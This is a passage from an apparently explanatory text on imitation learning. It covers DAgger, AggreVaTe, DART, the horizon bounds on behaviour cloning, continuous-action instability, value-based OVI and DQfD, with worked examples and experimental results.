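5. The learner trains a new policy on the whole dataset, and the next round begins.
6. After N rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

On the learner's turns, the environment receives the learner's action, even if the expert's label differs. The mixing parameter β starts at 1. In the simplest version, it is 0 from the second round on, so the learner acts alone. In another version, it halves every round, which stops an inexperienced learner from filling the dataset with states that a better policy would never visit. The theory requires only that the average of β over all rounds approaches zero.

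The three-state problem that made cloning's loss quadratic shows how the extra labels can help. The clone entered the bad state in 10% of its 100-step episodes and never left. Suppose that state has a way back, which the expert would take at once. A DAgger learner also reaches the bad state, and one label there can teach it to leave. Even if it never corrects its first mistake, it now loses one step's reward instead of 99, so the average loss per episode falls from 9.9 to 0.1.

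### No-regret learning

Each new policy visits somewhat different states, so a low error on the existing dataset doesn't guarantee a low error in the next round. Ross and colleagues deal with this by treating DAgger as online learning, a branch of theory in which the learner faces a new test every round. The learner commits to a policy and only then finds out its loss. In DAgger, the loss in round i is:

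ℓ_i(π) = how often π disagrees with the expert in the states visited in round i

Regret compares the policies that the learner actually used with the best single policy it could have chosen in hindsight:

average regret = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π_i) − the lowest value, over all policies π, of (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π)

Suppose the learner's policies disagreed with the expert 5% of the time over 20 rounds, and one fixed policy would have disagreed 3% of the time in the same states. The average regret is then 2 percentage points. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, even if an adversary chooses the tests.

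DAgger trains each new policy on all the data collected so far, an approach known in online learning as "follow the leader". Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), in *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, give an intuition for why this works. Each new round makes up a smaller share of the dataset, so the policy should eventually change very little between rounds. After 20 equal rounds, for example, the latest supplies only 5% of the data. Once the policy hardly changes, it visits nearly the same states each round, so a low error on the collected data carries over to the next round.

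Let ε be the error rate of the best single policy on the whole dataset. If the average regret is close to zero, the learner's policies disagree with the expert at an average rate close to ε in the states that they themselves reach. At least one policy must do as well as the average, but it may not be the last one, so DAgger ends with a validation step. Bagnell notes that the last policy is often good enough in practice.

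### From disagreements to lost reward

The performance difference lemma turns disagreements into lost reward. Let Q^E be the Q-function of the expert's policy. Then:

expert's expected return − learner's expected return = the sum, over steps t = 1 to H, of the average of [ Q^E(s, expert's action) − Q^E(s, learner's action) ]

Each average covers the states that the learner reaches at step t. The equation is exact and holds for any two policies.

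To prove it, suppose the learner acts for the first t steps of an episode and the expert acts for the rest. The return is the expert's when t = 0 and the learner's when t = H. Raising t by one changes who acts at a single step. The learner chooses every action before that step and the expert chooses every action after it, so the return changes by the difference in Q^E between their two actions at that step. Adding up all H changes gives the lemma.

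The bound follows quickly. When the learner and the expert choose the same action, the difference is zero. When they disagree, it is at most μ, the recoverability, which is the most reward that one wrong action can cost if the expert acts from then on. If the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states it reaches:

expert's expected return − learner's expected return ≤ μ × H × ε

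With H = 100 and ε = 1%, the learner loses at most 2 steps' reward if the expert can recover from any mistake with a loss of two steps' reward. If one mistake can lose the whole episode's reward, μ is about 100 and the bound is as weak as the one for cloning. Duisterhof and colleagues compare a wrong step in a flat field with one on a narrow mountain ridge. The learner may stumble equally often in both places, but it can keep walking only in the field.

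The corridor is like the ridge in that nobody can undo the mistake, which here is an "exit". Each exit loses 0.9, so an exit rate of 1% gives a bound of 0.9 × 10 × 1% = 0.09. The clone with the same exit rate already loses about that much, and DAgger can't collect recovery data because no states follow an exit.

Recoverability is one of several conditions for DAgger to work well. Another is that a single policy in the learner's class must do well, on average, across all the collected states. The policy needn't match the expert exactly, so this condition is weaker than realizability, but it can still fail. Bagnell describes a small drone that learned by DAgger to fly through dense forest almost as well as a human pilot. In many of its crashes, the drone dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding another. The controller reacted only to the current camera view,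 so more labels could not have supplied the first tree's position.

The proof also requires a no-regret learner. Ross and colleagues get one by assuming a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Linear models can meet this condition but deep networks generally do not, although Bagnell reports that DAgger often works well without it. The bound on how much data is needed is also very pessimistic. In the basic finite-sample version, the number of trajectories grows with μ²H². For a 1,000-step lap of a racing game, that is roughly a million laps even when μ = 1, whereas the learner in Ross and colleagues' racing test needed 15.

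### Racing, platform-game and handwriting tests

That test used Super Tux Kart, the driving game in which the clone kept falling off the track. The track floats in space, and the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track. The learner chose a steering angle five times a second from a screen image shrunk to 25 × 19 pixels. DAgger and SMILe each ran for 20 rounds. Each round was one lap, which gave about 1,000 labelled images.

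The clone did not improve with more data, because most of the expert's laps were nearly identical. SMILe's final policy still fell about twice per lap, while DAgger's almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. All three methods used the same kind of linear model, so the difference came from the states in the data and how the methods combined their policies.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner saw only features of the screen and its recent actions, and decided which of four buttons to press. Ross and colleagues measured how far Mario got in randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Training ran for 20 rounds, with 5,000 new data points per round. DAgger averaged 2,980 units when the learner acted alone after the first round, and 3,030 when β halved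 every round. Cloning did much worse and stopped improving. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and never showed how to get free.

When a poor learner was left in control in early rounds, Mario spent much of his time stuck in one place, which produced thousands of nearly identical examples. When the expert acted part of the time, the data still included those places, but Mario then moved on and reached others. Too much help slowed learning, though. When β fell by only 10% per round, performance was still rising after 20 rounds.

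The handwriting task contained about 6,600 words with 52,000 letters. The learner read each word from left to right, using its guess for each letter to help identify the next. Ross and colleagues trained on nine-tenths of the words and tested on the rest, then repeated this with a different tenth as the test set each time.

| Method | Letters correct |
|---|---|
| Each letter separately | 82% |
| Cloning, with the true previous letter during training | 83.6% |
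| DAgger, with the learner's own previous guess | 85.5% |

DAgger improves on cloning much less in letter recognition than in the games, because a wrong guess changes only the previous letter in the learner's next input and leaves the image of the next letter unchanged. DAgger helps more when an action changes most of what the learner sees next.

### AggreVaTe and the cost of a mistake

DAgger trains the learner to disagree with the expert as rarely as possible, so it treats all disagreements as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, point out that this can fail badly when a car drives beside a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is very easy to copy, so a policy that drives off immediately could have a low error rate.

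Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), asks what the expert could still achieve after each action. To collect one data point, it does the following:

1. It picks a random step t and lets the learner act until then. In the first round, the expert acts instead.
2. At step t it tries an exploratory action, a, which may be random.
3. The expert takes over and acts until the end of the episode.
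4. AggreVaTe records the state, the step, the action and the total reward from step t on.

Ross and Bagnell work with costs and call this total the expert's cost-to-go. In terms of reward, it is a Monte Carlo sample of Q^E(s, a). In the simplest version, the learner fits a Q-function to these samples and takes the highest-valued action, so it is a value-based agent. It does not bootstrap, and its data include actions the expert would avoid, along with their consequences.

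In an invented example, a car's camera can't distinguish two bends in fog, so the learner has to steer the same way at both. Nine times out of ten the car is at the first bend, where the expert steers left around a puddle and steering right loses 1 unit of reward. Otherwise it is at the second bend, where the expert steers right and steering left sends the car over a cliff, losing 50 units.

| Learner steers | Disagrees with the expert | Average reward lost |
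|---|---|---|
| Left | 10% of the time | 5.0 |
| Right | 90% of the time | 0.9 |

DAgger learns to steer left because that copies the expert more often, while AggreVaTe learns to steer right and drives through a lot of puddles. If the bends looked different on camera, both methods could learn the correct action for each, so the difference between the methods matters mainly when some mistakes are unavoidable.

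AggreVaTe's guarantee also grows linearly with the horizon, but it has no separate factor of μ because the training loss already measures how much each mistake hurts performance. AggreVaTe collects data much more slowly than DAgger because it may need a whole episode for one label, while DAgger gets H labels from an episode of H steps. Ross and Bagnell suggest training a reasonable policy with DAgger first, then refining it with AggreVaTe.

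AggreVaTe can also produce a poor policy when the expert is very skilled. Suppose a short, narrow road to the goal runs between two cliffs, and a longer road is safe. The expert drives the short road quickly, so its Q-values favour that route. AggreVaTe then steers the learner towards the short road even if no policy in the learner's class can stay on it.

Ross and Bagnell's second algorithm avoids this by swapping the roles. The expert or another exploration policy provides the starting states, and the learner finishes the episode, so the Q-values reflect what the learner can do. The guarantee then depends on how closely those starting states match the states a good policy would visit.

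### What it costs to label the learner's states

A planning program can label any number of states, but people find labeling difficult. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) asked ten people to train a robot to separate one object from a cluster on a table. Each person trained it both by steering it through the task and by correcting its recorded attempts, as in DAgger. After 60 trajectories, the policies trained on demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time and those trained on corrections 40%.

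The participants' corrections were often inconsistent. A person steering a robot sees the effect of each movement and can adjust, whereas someone labelling a recording has to imagine the effect. The robot's mistakes also led to awkward positions that required more complicated movements than the task itself. The gap was statistically significant, but its exact size is uncertain because the study had only ten participants and one task.

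Laskey and colleagues also compared the methods on 100 random grid worlds, using a perfect simulated expert to remove human error. DAgger did better when the learner was a linear model that could not represent the expert's policy. When the learner was a deep decision tree that could represent the policy, the two methods reached the expert's performance equally fast, even with 30% of the labels random. The linear bound may therefore matter less for a learner that can copy the expert closely.

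An early policy may also drive a real robot into dangerous states, and retraining after every round takes computing time. When β is between 0 and 1, the expert and learner take turns at the controls, so a human expert has to steer a machine that keeps acting on its own.

### Disturbing the expert instead

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) instead keeps the expert in control and adds random noise to its commands during a demonstration, so the robot drifts off course and the expert has to bring it back. The dataset records the action the expert intended, not the disturbed one, which avoids the problem Pomerleau saw in having the driver swerve on purpose.

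Too little noise shows too few mistakes, and too much takes the robot to states that it will never visit in use. DART therefore estimates the noise from the learner's own errors. It trains a policy on the demonstrations so far and compares its actions with the expert's. With discrete actions, the noise rate is simply the share of steps on which they disagree. With continuous actions, DART uses the covariance of the differences:

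Σ̂ = average of (learner's action − expert's action)(learner's action − expert's action)ᵀ

Σ̂ captures the direction of the learner's errors as well as their size. If the learner's errors are mostly in one joint, the noise mostly affects that joint. DART can then scale Σ̂ up or down to match an estimate of the final policy's total error.

On four simulated walking and running robots, with a trained policy as the expert, DART performed as well as DAgger. Cloning fell short on two of them, Walker and Humanoid. On Humanoid, the most complex, DART needed about a third of DAgger's computing time. While collecting data, DART's disturbed expert earned 5% less reward than usual, whereas the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less. Untuned noise of the same size in every direction did poorly.

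Four people then trained a real robot to reach a mustard bottle behind other objects. Each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more under each condition. Cloning succeeded 49% of the time, while DART succeeded 79% of the time with noise scaled to three times the measured error. Doubling that noise lowered DART's success to 72%, possibly because it made the robot too hard to control. Laskey and colleagues did not test DAgger on this task. Their analysis assumes that the noise doesn't change how the expert behaves, which may not be true of people.

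### Making recovery data without disturbing the expert

In *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, Wang and Kantor (2026) add noise after the expert's demonstrations rather than during them. Their learner is a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into a sequence of actions. They compare its predictions with the expert's recorded movements to find the typical direction of its errors. To estimate the size of these errors, they simulate blends of expert and learner, gradually increase the learner's influence, and extrapolate to the learner acting alone. They then generate states around the recorded path and a smooth route from each state back to the path.

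They added these recovery data to HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the expert decides when to take over. On a simulated arm with three joints, cloning 500 demonstrations gave a success rate of 68.0%. HG-DAgger raised it to 79.9% after one round and 87.3% after five. With the recovery data, the rates were 82.0% and 89.3%, and the average gain over the five rounds was 2.8 percentage points.

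This matched the best of five fixed noise levels without a search. The best fixed level fell from 8–16 times the arm's typical movement per step in the first round to 2–4 times by the fourth, because a better policy makes smaller errors.

In a more realistic simulation of an arm reaching for an engine lever, HG-DAgger had a success rate of about 58%, no better than cloning. Most failures were collisions in the first second, which left the expert little time to step in. Recovery data raised the success rate to 68.8% after one round and 63.4% after two, but with only three runs, the standard errors were more than four percentage points. The expert in both tests was a path-planning program, so the results do not show how much human effort the method would save.

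*Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (Park and Lee, 2026) presents PARS, a method that needs no further expert data. It applies to policies that predict 20 actions at a time. During training, PARS adds a random error to the robot's reading of its own joints and gripper, then requires only the last ten predicted actions to follow the demonstrated path. The first ten have no target for that altered reading, so the policy can use them to return to the path. Ordinary noise augmentation keeps all 20 original targets, which teaches the policy to ignore the displacement instead of correcting it.

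Park and Lee tested six kinds of policy on 51 simulated robot-arm tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task:

| Policy | Cloning | With ordinary noise augmentation | With PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 58.0% | 60.0% | 66.9% |
| Streaming flow | 49.8% | 46.7% | 61.6% |
| Transformer | 57.4% | 59.3% | 67.7% |
| ACT | 58.8% | 60.0% | 68.2% |
| Diffusion | 47.6% | 46.2% | 56.0% |
| Diffusion with filtering (KDPE) | 53.5% | 56.7% | 60.2% |

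PARS improved every average by 7 to 12 points, but these figures probably overstate the benefit. They use the best PARS setting for each task, and each success rate comes from 50 episodes, which gives a standard error of about 7 points for a typical task. Picking the highest of several such scores would raise the average even if the settings were equally good.

A separate measurement supports the recovery explanation. Park and Lee started the policies from states where ordinary clones had drifted off course. With PARS, four of the six moved back towards the demonstrated positions. The other two, both diffusion policies, drifted further away, but by less than without PARS. PARS changes only the robot's reading of itself, not the rest of the scene, so it can't teach a robot to deal with objects it has disturbed.

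## When does asking the expert on the learner's own states beat collecting more demonstrations?

Labelling the learner's mistakes takes considerable effort, which a developer could instead spend on recording more ordinary demonstrations. The classical bounds favour DAgger if the expert can recover from a mistake with little extra loss, because DAgger's loss then grows linearly with the horizon while cloning's grows quadratically. Later work shows that this comparison exaggerates the risk of cloning in some common cases and badly understates it in others.

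### Counting whole episodes instead of steps

Foster and colleagues traced much of the quadratic gap to the way the classical proof counts mistakes. The proof bounds the error rate per step, ε, and multiplies it by H to bound the chance of a mistake anywhere in the episode, even though the demonstrations bound that chance directly.

Suppose a learner chooses among 1,000 deterministic policies, including the expert's, and keeps every policy that matches all 200 demonstrations. A policy that departs from the expert's at some point in at least 5% of episodes has at most a 0.95^200 chance of matching them all, or about 1 in 29,000. The chance that the learner keeps any such policy is therefore below 4%. This bound is the same whether episodes have 10 steps or 10,000.

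The result also holds for the states the learner reaches by itself, because the learner and the expert visit the same states until they first disagree. The expected loss is therefore at most the chance of a disagreement times R, the highest possible total reward.

In the three-state problem that made cloning's loss quadratic, the clone made mistakes only in the start state. A set of n demonstrations contains n examples of that state, however long the episodes are. The clone's error rate there falls roughly as 1/n, so its loss is about H/n instead of H²/n. The classical bound still holds for a given ε, but in this problem the same number of demonstrations produces a smaller ε when episodes are longer.

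In practice, a network rarely matches every recorded action, and the choice of training loss then matters. Foster and colleagues use the log loss, which is already standard for language models:

loss = the sum, over all recorded steps, of log [ 1 / π(expert's action | s) ]

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the policy with the lowest total is the one most likely to reproduce the expert's complete sequences of actions.

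To compare policies over whole trajectories, Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance:

D² = the sum, over all possible trajectories, of (√p − √q)²

Here p and q are the trajectory's probabilities under the learner and the expert. If the policy class contains the expert's policy and has N members, cloning with the log loss gives D² ≤ 2 log(N/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. For a deterministic expert, they also proved:

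expert's expected return − learner's expected return ≤ 4R × D²

The loss is on the order of R log N / n, with no factor of H. If training stops slightly short of the best fit, the additional loss is also proportional to R. If the fit is measured by counting wrong actions instead, the same shortfall can reintroduce the factor of H.

### What sharing one policy across time changes

The bounds can still depend on the horizon H through N. A learner that uses the same network at every step has no more to learn in longer episodes unless the task itself becomes more complicated, but a learner with a separate policy for each step has H policies to learn. The table gives the bounds for a deterministic expert, omitting constants and minor logarithmic factors. In the second row, N is the number of candidate policies for each step.

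| Policy class | Cloning, total reward at most R | Cloning, up to 1 reward per step | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy shared across steps | R log N / n | H log N / n | μH log N / n |
| A separate policy for each step | RH log N / n | H² log N / n | μH log N / n |

DAgger keeps its classical advantage over cloning when each time step has a separate policy. For a task of 1,000 steps where a mistake loses at most two steps' reward, its bound is 500 times lower than cloning's. When all steps share one policy, DAgger's bound is no better than cloning's unless a mistake loses less than one step's reward. Foster and colleagues consider the shared case more relevant because virtually all applied work shares parameters across time.

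They also proved that no other interactive method can do better on every problem. For any n and H, there is a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies where every method loses on the order of H/n, even though μ is only 1. To see why, suppose one episode in n starts in a rare state and stays there for all H steps, and two possible experts act differently in it. After n episodes, there is about a 37% chance that the learner has never seen that state. In that case, an interactive expert can't help, because the learner never had a chance to ask about that state.

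Interaction helps if the learner can visit informative states. Foster and colleagues added to their problem a state that reveals which expert the learner is dealing with. An algorithm that deliberately visits this state needs only a few episodes, however long they are. DAgger gains nothing from the added state because it queries the expert only about states that its policies happen to reach.

### Walker2d, BeamRider and the remaining gaps

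Foster and colleagues tested behavior cloning on the simulated walking robot Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider, with episodes of 50 to 500 steps. The experts were networks trained with PPO, and the learners had the same architecture, so the learners could represent the expert's policy. The researchers scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was 1 at every episode length.

For a fixed number of demonstrations, the clone's loss on Walker2d hardly changed as the horizon grew. On BeamRider it fell slightly, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples. The loss grew with the horizon when a small language model had to close sequences of brackets in the right order. The expert network's weights also grew, which suggests that longer sequences required a more complex policy. None of these experiments included an interactive method, so they don't show whether DAgger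 would have done better with the same number of labels.

An expert that chooses its actions randomly is harder to copy, because one recorded action doesn't show how often the expert takes each action in that state. The number of demonstrations needed for a given total loss can again grow with H², where H is the horizon, and querying the expert interactively can't remove this growth in the worst case. The growth becomes linear in H if no single action can change the expert's expected return by more than a small constant.

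The theory is also incomplete when no policy in the class matches the expert exactly. If the best available policy has a per-step error rate of ε, simple cloning can lose on the order of RHε no matter how many demonstrations it has. If the best policy meets the stricter condition of being close to the expert over whole trajectories, the loss from the mismatch does not grow with H. Foster and colleagues leave open how much interaction helps between these cases.

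### When actions are continuous

A robot's motor command can take any value in a range, so a learner will almost never reproduce it exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that this undermines the argument about whole episodes. In their example, a learner observes a smooth function of one variable, without noise, at n random points. It can reduce its typical error to about 1/n, but it still has a 100% chance of making some error at a new point. Every episode then contains a disagreement with the expert, and the loss depends on whether small errors fade or grow.

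They can grow exponentially. In one of the paper's simple examples, the state is a single number, x, and the action, u, is added to it:

next x = ξ × ρ × x + u

Suppose the learner is given ρ = 1.05 but not whether ξ is +1 or −1. The expert keeps x at zero, so the demonstrations contain no information about ξ. Close to zero, any smooth deterministic policy behaves roughly like u = kx, which multiplies the error at each step by k + 1.05 or k − 1.05, depending on ξ. With k = −1.05, the policy removes the error in one step for one value of ξ and more than doubles it for the other. The safest choice is k = 0, and even then an error of 0.001 grows to 0.13 in 100 steps.

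That system is unstable, since errors grow if nobody intervenes. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a similar problem can occur in stable systems, where disturbances die away quickly both under the expert's control and with no control at all. They constructed two such systems with identical demonstrations, but each expert's policy is unstable in the other system. A smooth policy that closely copies the recorded actions must therefore be unstable in at least one of them. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert.

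A learner that can achieve error ε on the expert's states can have an error on the order of 1.05^H × ε when it acts on its own for H steps, up to a limit that depends on how smooth its policy is. For 200 steps, 1.05^H is about 17,000. This applies to offline reinforcement learning as well as cloning, provided the final policy is smooth, reacts only to the current state and has no randomness beyond noise that is the same in every state.

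Policies that break these conditions can do better. In the one-number example, a policy can alternate between u = −1.05x and u = +1.05x. One of the two is right for either value of ξ, so the error reaches zero within two steps. Simchowitz and colleagues tested several practical methods on their difficult stable system. Diffusion policies did better than ordinary cloning, and predicting several actions at a time (action chunking) improved them further. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system is stable by itself. During one cloning run, the policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error when running the system rose, so checking only the demonstrations would have missed the problem.

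The result is worse for unstable systems. Errors can double at every step, and no offline method can prevent this in general, even with random policies or a memory of past states. Alternating actions solved the problem with a one-dimensional state, but the general proof needs a state with many dimensions, and the number required grows slowly with the horizon.

More varied expert data can still help in unstable systems. If the expert can recover from disturbances and the states it visits are spread smoothly enough around its usual path, errors in ordinary behavior cloning don't grow exponentially once the training error is small. Adding noise to the expert's commands, as DART does, can provide this spread if the commands can push the system in every direction.

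An interactive expert would also resolve both small examples. The learner's first error moves the system off the expert's path, and the expert's correction there would show which system it is. Simchowitz and colleagues do not analyse interaction, so it is unclear how often this would work in larger systems. Exponential growth is also a worst case. Foster and colleagues found almost no growth in Walker2d, which has continuous actions.

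### Learning the expert's values without seeing rewards

Interaction can also help for a reason unrelated to the horizon. Foster and colleagues describe a family of two-step tasks in which the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern and the second action is easy to learn. A learner with only demonstrations has to reproduce the pattern, while DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn to correct it at the second step, so it needs far fewer episodes.

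Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, extend this idea to learners that represent values. Their learner never receives a reward so, unlike AggreVaTe, it has to find a useful Q-function from only the states and the expert's actions.

Realizability of the expert's Q-function, Q^E (value realizability), can be much easier to satisfy than realizability of the expert's policy, because a Q-function need not represent how the expert chooses between equally good actions.

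One of Viano and colleagues' examples resembles a robot whose camera also shows a television in the background. The camera image consists of n bits, and a complicated rule turns them into a single hidden bit. The expert takes action 0 or 1 according to that bit. Both actions are equally safe, but a third is unsafe. A learner has to decode the image to copy the expert exactly, whereas the expert's Q-function, Q^E, only has to separate the two safe actions from the unsafe one. With ten bits, a class that contains every possible expert needs at least 2^1013 policies, but a class of Q-functions with two adjustable numbers is enough. A policy that always takes action 0 would perform perfectly, as they acknowledge, so the task is difficult only for a learner that tries to match the expert's actions.

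When the expert is optimal, the value-based approach never needs a larger class, because the learner can turn each candidate policy into a Q-function that gives the maximum value to the actions the policy may take and zero to the rest. This function is good enough for the algorithm below, though it is not the true Q^E. The construction can fail when the expert is flawed. If the expert takes the right action 90% of the time and a useless one 10% of the time, the function gives both the same value, and the learner may choose between them at random.

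### The OVI algorithm

OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning) starts from the performance difference lemma, which expresses the learner's loss as the gap in Q^E, the expert's Q-function, between the expert's actions and the learner's in the states the learner reaches. OVI assumes that Q^E, though unknown, belongs to a given class of Q-functions. It therefore looks for a policy whose actions score about as well as the expert's under every function in that class.

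OVI learns a separate policy for each step of the episode, from first to last, as Forward Training does. For step h, it does the following:

1. It runs the policies already learned for the earlier steps many times, and asks the expert for an action in each state reached at step h.
2. It starts with a policy, π_1, that chooses every action with equal probability.
3. In round k, it picks the Q-function that most favours the expert's actions over the current policy's:

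   Q_k = the member of the class with the highest sum of [ Q(s, expert's action) − average of Q(s, a) when π_k chooses a ]

4. It makes the actions that Q_k rates highly more likely:

   π_{k+1}(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) × exp(η Q_k(s, a))

5. After K rounds of steps 3 and 4, it averages all K policies to get the final policy for step h, and then moves on to the next step.

The corridor's first state illustrates an OVI update. Suppose the class contains two Q-functions. One gives "forward" a value of 1 and "exit" 0.1, and the other reverses these values. The expert's label is "forward". The initial policy chooses each action half the time, so its average value is 0.55 under either function. The expert's action is worth 0.45 more than this average under the first function and 0.45 less under the second, so OVI picks the first. With η = 1, the probability of "forward" rises from 50% to 71%, and another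 round raises it to 86%. The final average of the policies still includes the early ones, but their share shrinks as K grows.

OVI learns one step at a time, which keeps the training states fixed. If it updated every step at once, each change would alter the states reached at later steps, and the expert's labels would no longer come from the right distribution.

The number of expert labels that OVI needs depends on the size of the class of Q-functions and not on the size of any policy class. But it grows quickly with the horizon and the required accuracy. If the total reward cannot exceed Q_max and the permitted loss is ε, the bound is on the order of:

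H⁵ × Q_max⁴ × log(number of actions) × log(number of Q-functions) / ε⁴

With Q_max fixed, doubling the horizon multiplies this by 32. Cloning with a shared policy and a deterministic expert would not need more demonstrations, although each would be twice as long. A variant called OVI+ reduces the growth in labels to H³/ε², but the learner still needs about as much practice. Viano and colleagues do not know whether value-based imitation has to use this much data. Cloning is still the better choice in theory for a long task where the learner can represent the expert's policy.

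### Why more demonstrations may not be enough

Viano and colleagues proved that value realizability is not enough for an offline learner. Their first proof uses three states: a start, a detour and an end. From the start, the learner can go directly to the end or go to the detour. In the detour, it must choose left or right, and one of them carries a penalty of 1. The expert knows which is safe but always takes the direct route, so the demonstrations never show the detour.

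There are two possible Q^E functions, one for each safe direction, and both give the two first actions the same value because the expert would lose nothing on the detour either. A policy that depends only on these values must choose between the first actions at random. It takes the detour half the time and, averaged over the two possible problems, picks the wrong direction there half the time. Its average loss is 1/4, and more demonstrations can't reduce it. This holds for greedy policies that break ties at random and for policies that turn Q-values into probabilities.

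Cloning solves this problem easily because it only has to remember the expert's first action, so the second proof covers every offline method. It adds X rare start states, each with its own detour, and the direct action varies unpredictably between starts. The safe direction is the same in every detour, so the class still needs only two Q-functions. An offline learner has to see most of the start states to learn their direct actions. To keep its expected loss below ε, it needs on the order of X/ε demonstrations, which is about 100,000 when X = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, ignoring a constant factor. An interactive learner can take any detour, ask the expert once which direction is safe, and use the answer everywhere.

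Knowing only the reward function is not enough, even with interaction, because the learner then knows which states are good but not which actions lead to them. The table shows what is possible in multi-step tasks. "Yes" means that the data needed grows at most polynomially with the horizon, the required accuracy and the logarithm of the size of the class.

| The learner can represent | Demonstrations only | Interactive expert |
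|---|---|---|
| The reward function | No | No |
| The expert's Q-function | No | Yes, with OVI |
| The expert's policy | Yes, with cloning | Yes, with DAgger |

The last row assumes reliable labels. If some of the recorded actions in the demonstrations come from a different policy, offline methods that fit a policy can need exponentially many samples. An interactive algorithm avoids this, according to a 2026 result by Sriraman and colleagues that Viano and colleagues cite for both points.

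Better coverage can remove the need for interaction. SPOIL, an offline algorithm that Moulin, Neu and Viano introduced in 2025, also trains a policy against a Q-function but uses only the expert's states. Its original guarantee requires the class to contain the Q-function of every policy the algorithm might produce, a much stronger condition than containing Q^E alone. Viano and colleagues proved that containing Q^E is enough if the expert is optimal and the learner's policies never visit a state more than C times as often as the expert does.

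In the three-state problem, no finite C works because the expert never visits the detour. If the expert went there in 5% of episodes and the learner in 50%, the ratio of learner to expert visits for that state would be 10. SPOIL's general bound grows with C⁴, so a ratio of 10 multiplies it by 10,000. Viano and colleagues do not expect real demonstrations to meet the coverage condition easily.

### Small learners and different routes to the same return

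Viano and colleagues tested these ideas on CartPole, Acrobot, LunarLander and Pendulum, four standard control tasks. The expert network had two hidden layers of 64 units each. The learners also had two hidden layers, with widths of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. Cloning and SPOIL received ten expert trajectories, while for DAgger and OVI the expert labelled one learner trajectory in each of ten rounds. They ran every method with 50 random seeds.

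With 64 units per layer, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks, but their returns fell as the networks shrank. OVI had the best average return at every size and performed well even with two units per layer. SPOIL generally declined faster than OVI. Whether value learning or interaction mattered more depended on the task. On CartPole and Acrobot, the value-based methods, OVI and SPOIL, clearly beat cloning and DAgger. On LunarLander and Pendulum, the interactive methods, OVI and DAgger, did best.

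These results fit the theory but do not test it very directly. The researchers used width as a stand-in for realizability and did not establish which networks could represent Q^E. They ran an approximation of OVI that used one policy for the whole episode and trained on a mixture of expert and learner states. They chose each method's settings at full width and reused them for the smaller networks, and this may have favored some methods over others. The tasks are small compared with those in most current robotics research.

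In a separate experiment on an extended version of the three-state problem, which has a huge number of optimal policies, OVI reached the expert's return with far fewer samples than DAgger. The distance between the learner's trajectories and the expert's shrank steadily for DAgger but stayed constant for OVI, which had learned a different way to earn the same return. OVI therefore suits tasks where only the return matters. If the expert chooses a route for reasons that the reward leaves out, such as a passenger's comfort, OVI's training does not favor that route.

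## How can demonstrations and the agent's own experience be combined?

DAgger and OVI need an expert who can answer questions throughout training. More often, a developer has only a fixed set of recordings and an environment that gives rewards. Recordings can lead an agent to a reward that random exploration would take a very long time to find, and the agent's own attempts correct its estimates for actions missing from the recordings.

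The simplest way to combine demonstrations with the agent's own experience is to put both in the replay buffer and run Q-learning as usual. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, tried two versions of this on the Atari games Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert. Both did much worse than their method, DQfD, which also trains the agent to prefer the demonstrator's actions.

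### Pre-training with a margin

DQfD begins with 750,000 updates on the demonstrations alone. Each update reduces a weighted sum of four losses:

- The one-step Q-learning loss compares each estimate with the usual bootstrapped target.
- The ten-step loss uses ten recorded rewards before bootstrapping, so values spread back faster along a demonstration.
- The margin loss makes the demonstrator's action score higher than the others.
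- A penalty on large network weights limits overfitting to a small dataset.

The margin loss for a state s is:

margin loss = max over a of [ Q(s, a) + ℓ(a) ] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, and ℓ(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The loss is zero only when the estimated value of the demonstrator's action is at least 0.8 higher than that of every other action.

Suppose the demonstrator moved left in a state with three possible actions:

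| Action | Estimate | Estimate plus margin |
|---|---|---|
| Left (demonstrator's choice) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Right | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Jump | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The loss is 3.3 − 2.0 = 1.3. Training raises the estimate for "left" and lowers the one for "right" by equal amounts, until they are 2.65 and 1.85. The estimate for "jump" is already low enough, so the loss doesn't directly affect it.

If the demonstrator never moved right, the 2.5 is extrapolated without any data on that action, and Q-learning alone would spread it to earlier states. The margin keeps the value of "right" below an estimate that recorded rewards support. But the margin only affects how actions rank within a state. The Q-learning losses link the values of successive states, so the agent can continue with ordinary Q-learning once it starts to act.

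From then on, the agent adds its own transitions to the buffer and overwrites the oldest of these when the buffer is full, but it never discards a demonstration. Prioritised replay determines how often each kind of data is sampled, with a small bonus for demonstrations. The margin loss applies only to demonstrations.

### How DQfD did on 42 Atari games

A human played each game between three and twelve times, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 transitions per game. Hester and colleagues compared DQfD with an improved DQN agent that had no demonstrations. DQfD did better over the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games, and the DQN agent took 83 million steps on average to catch up.

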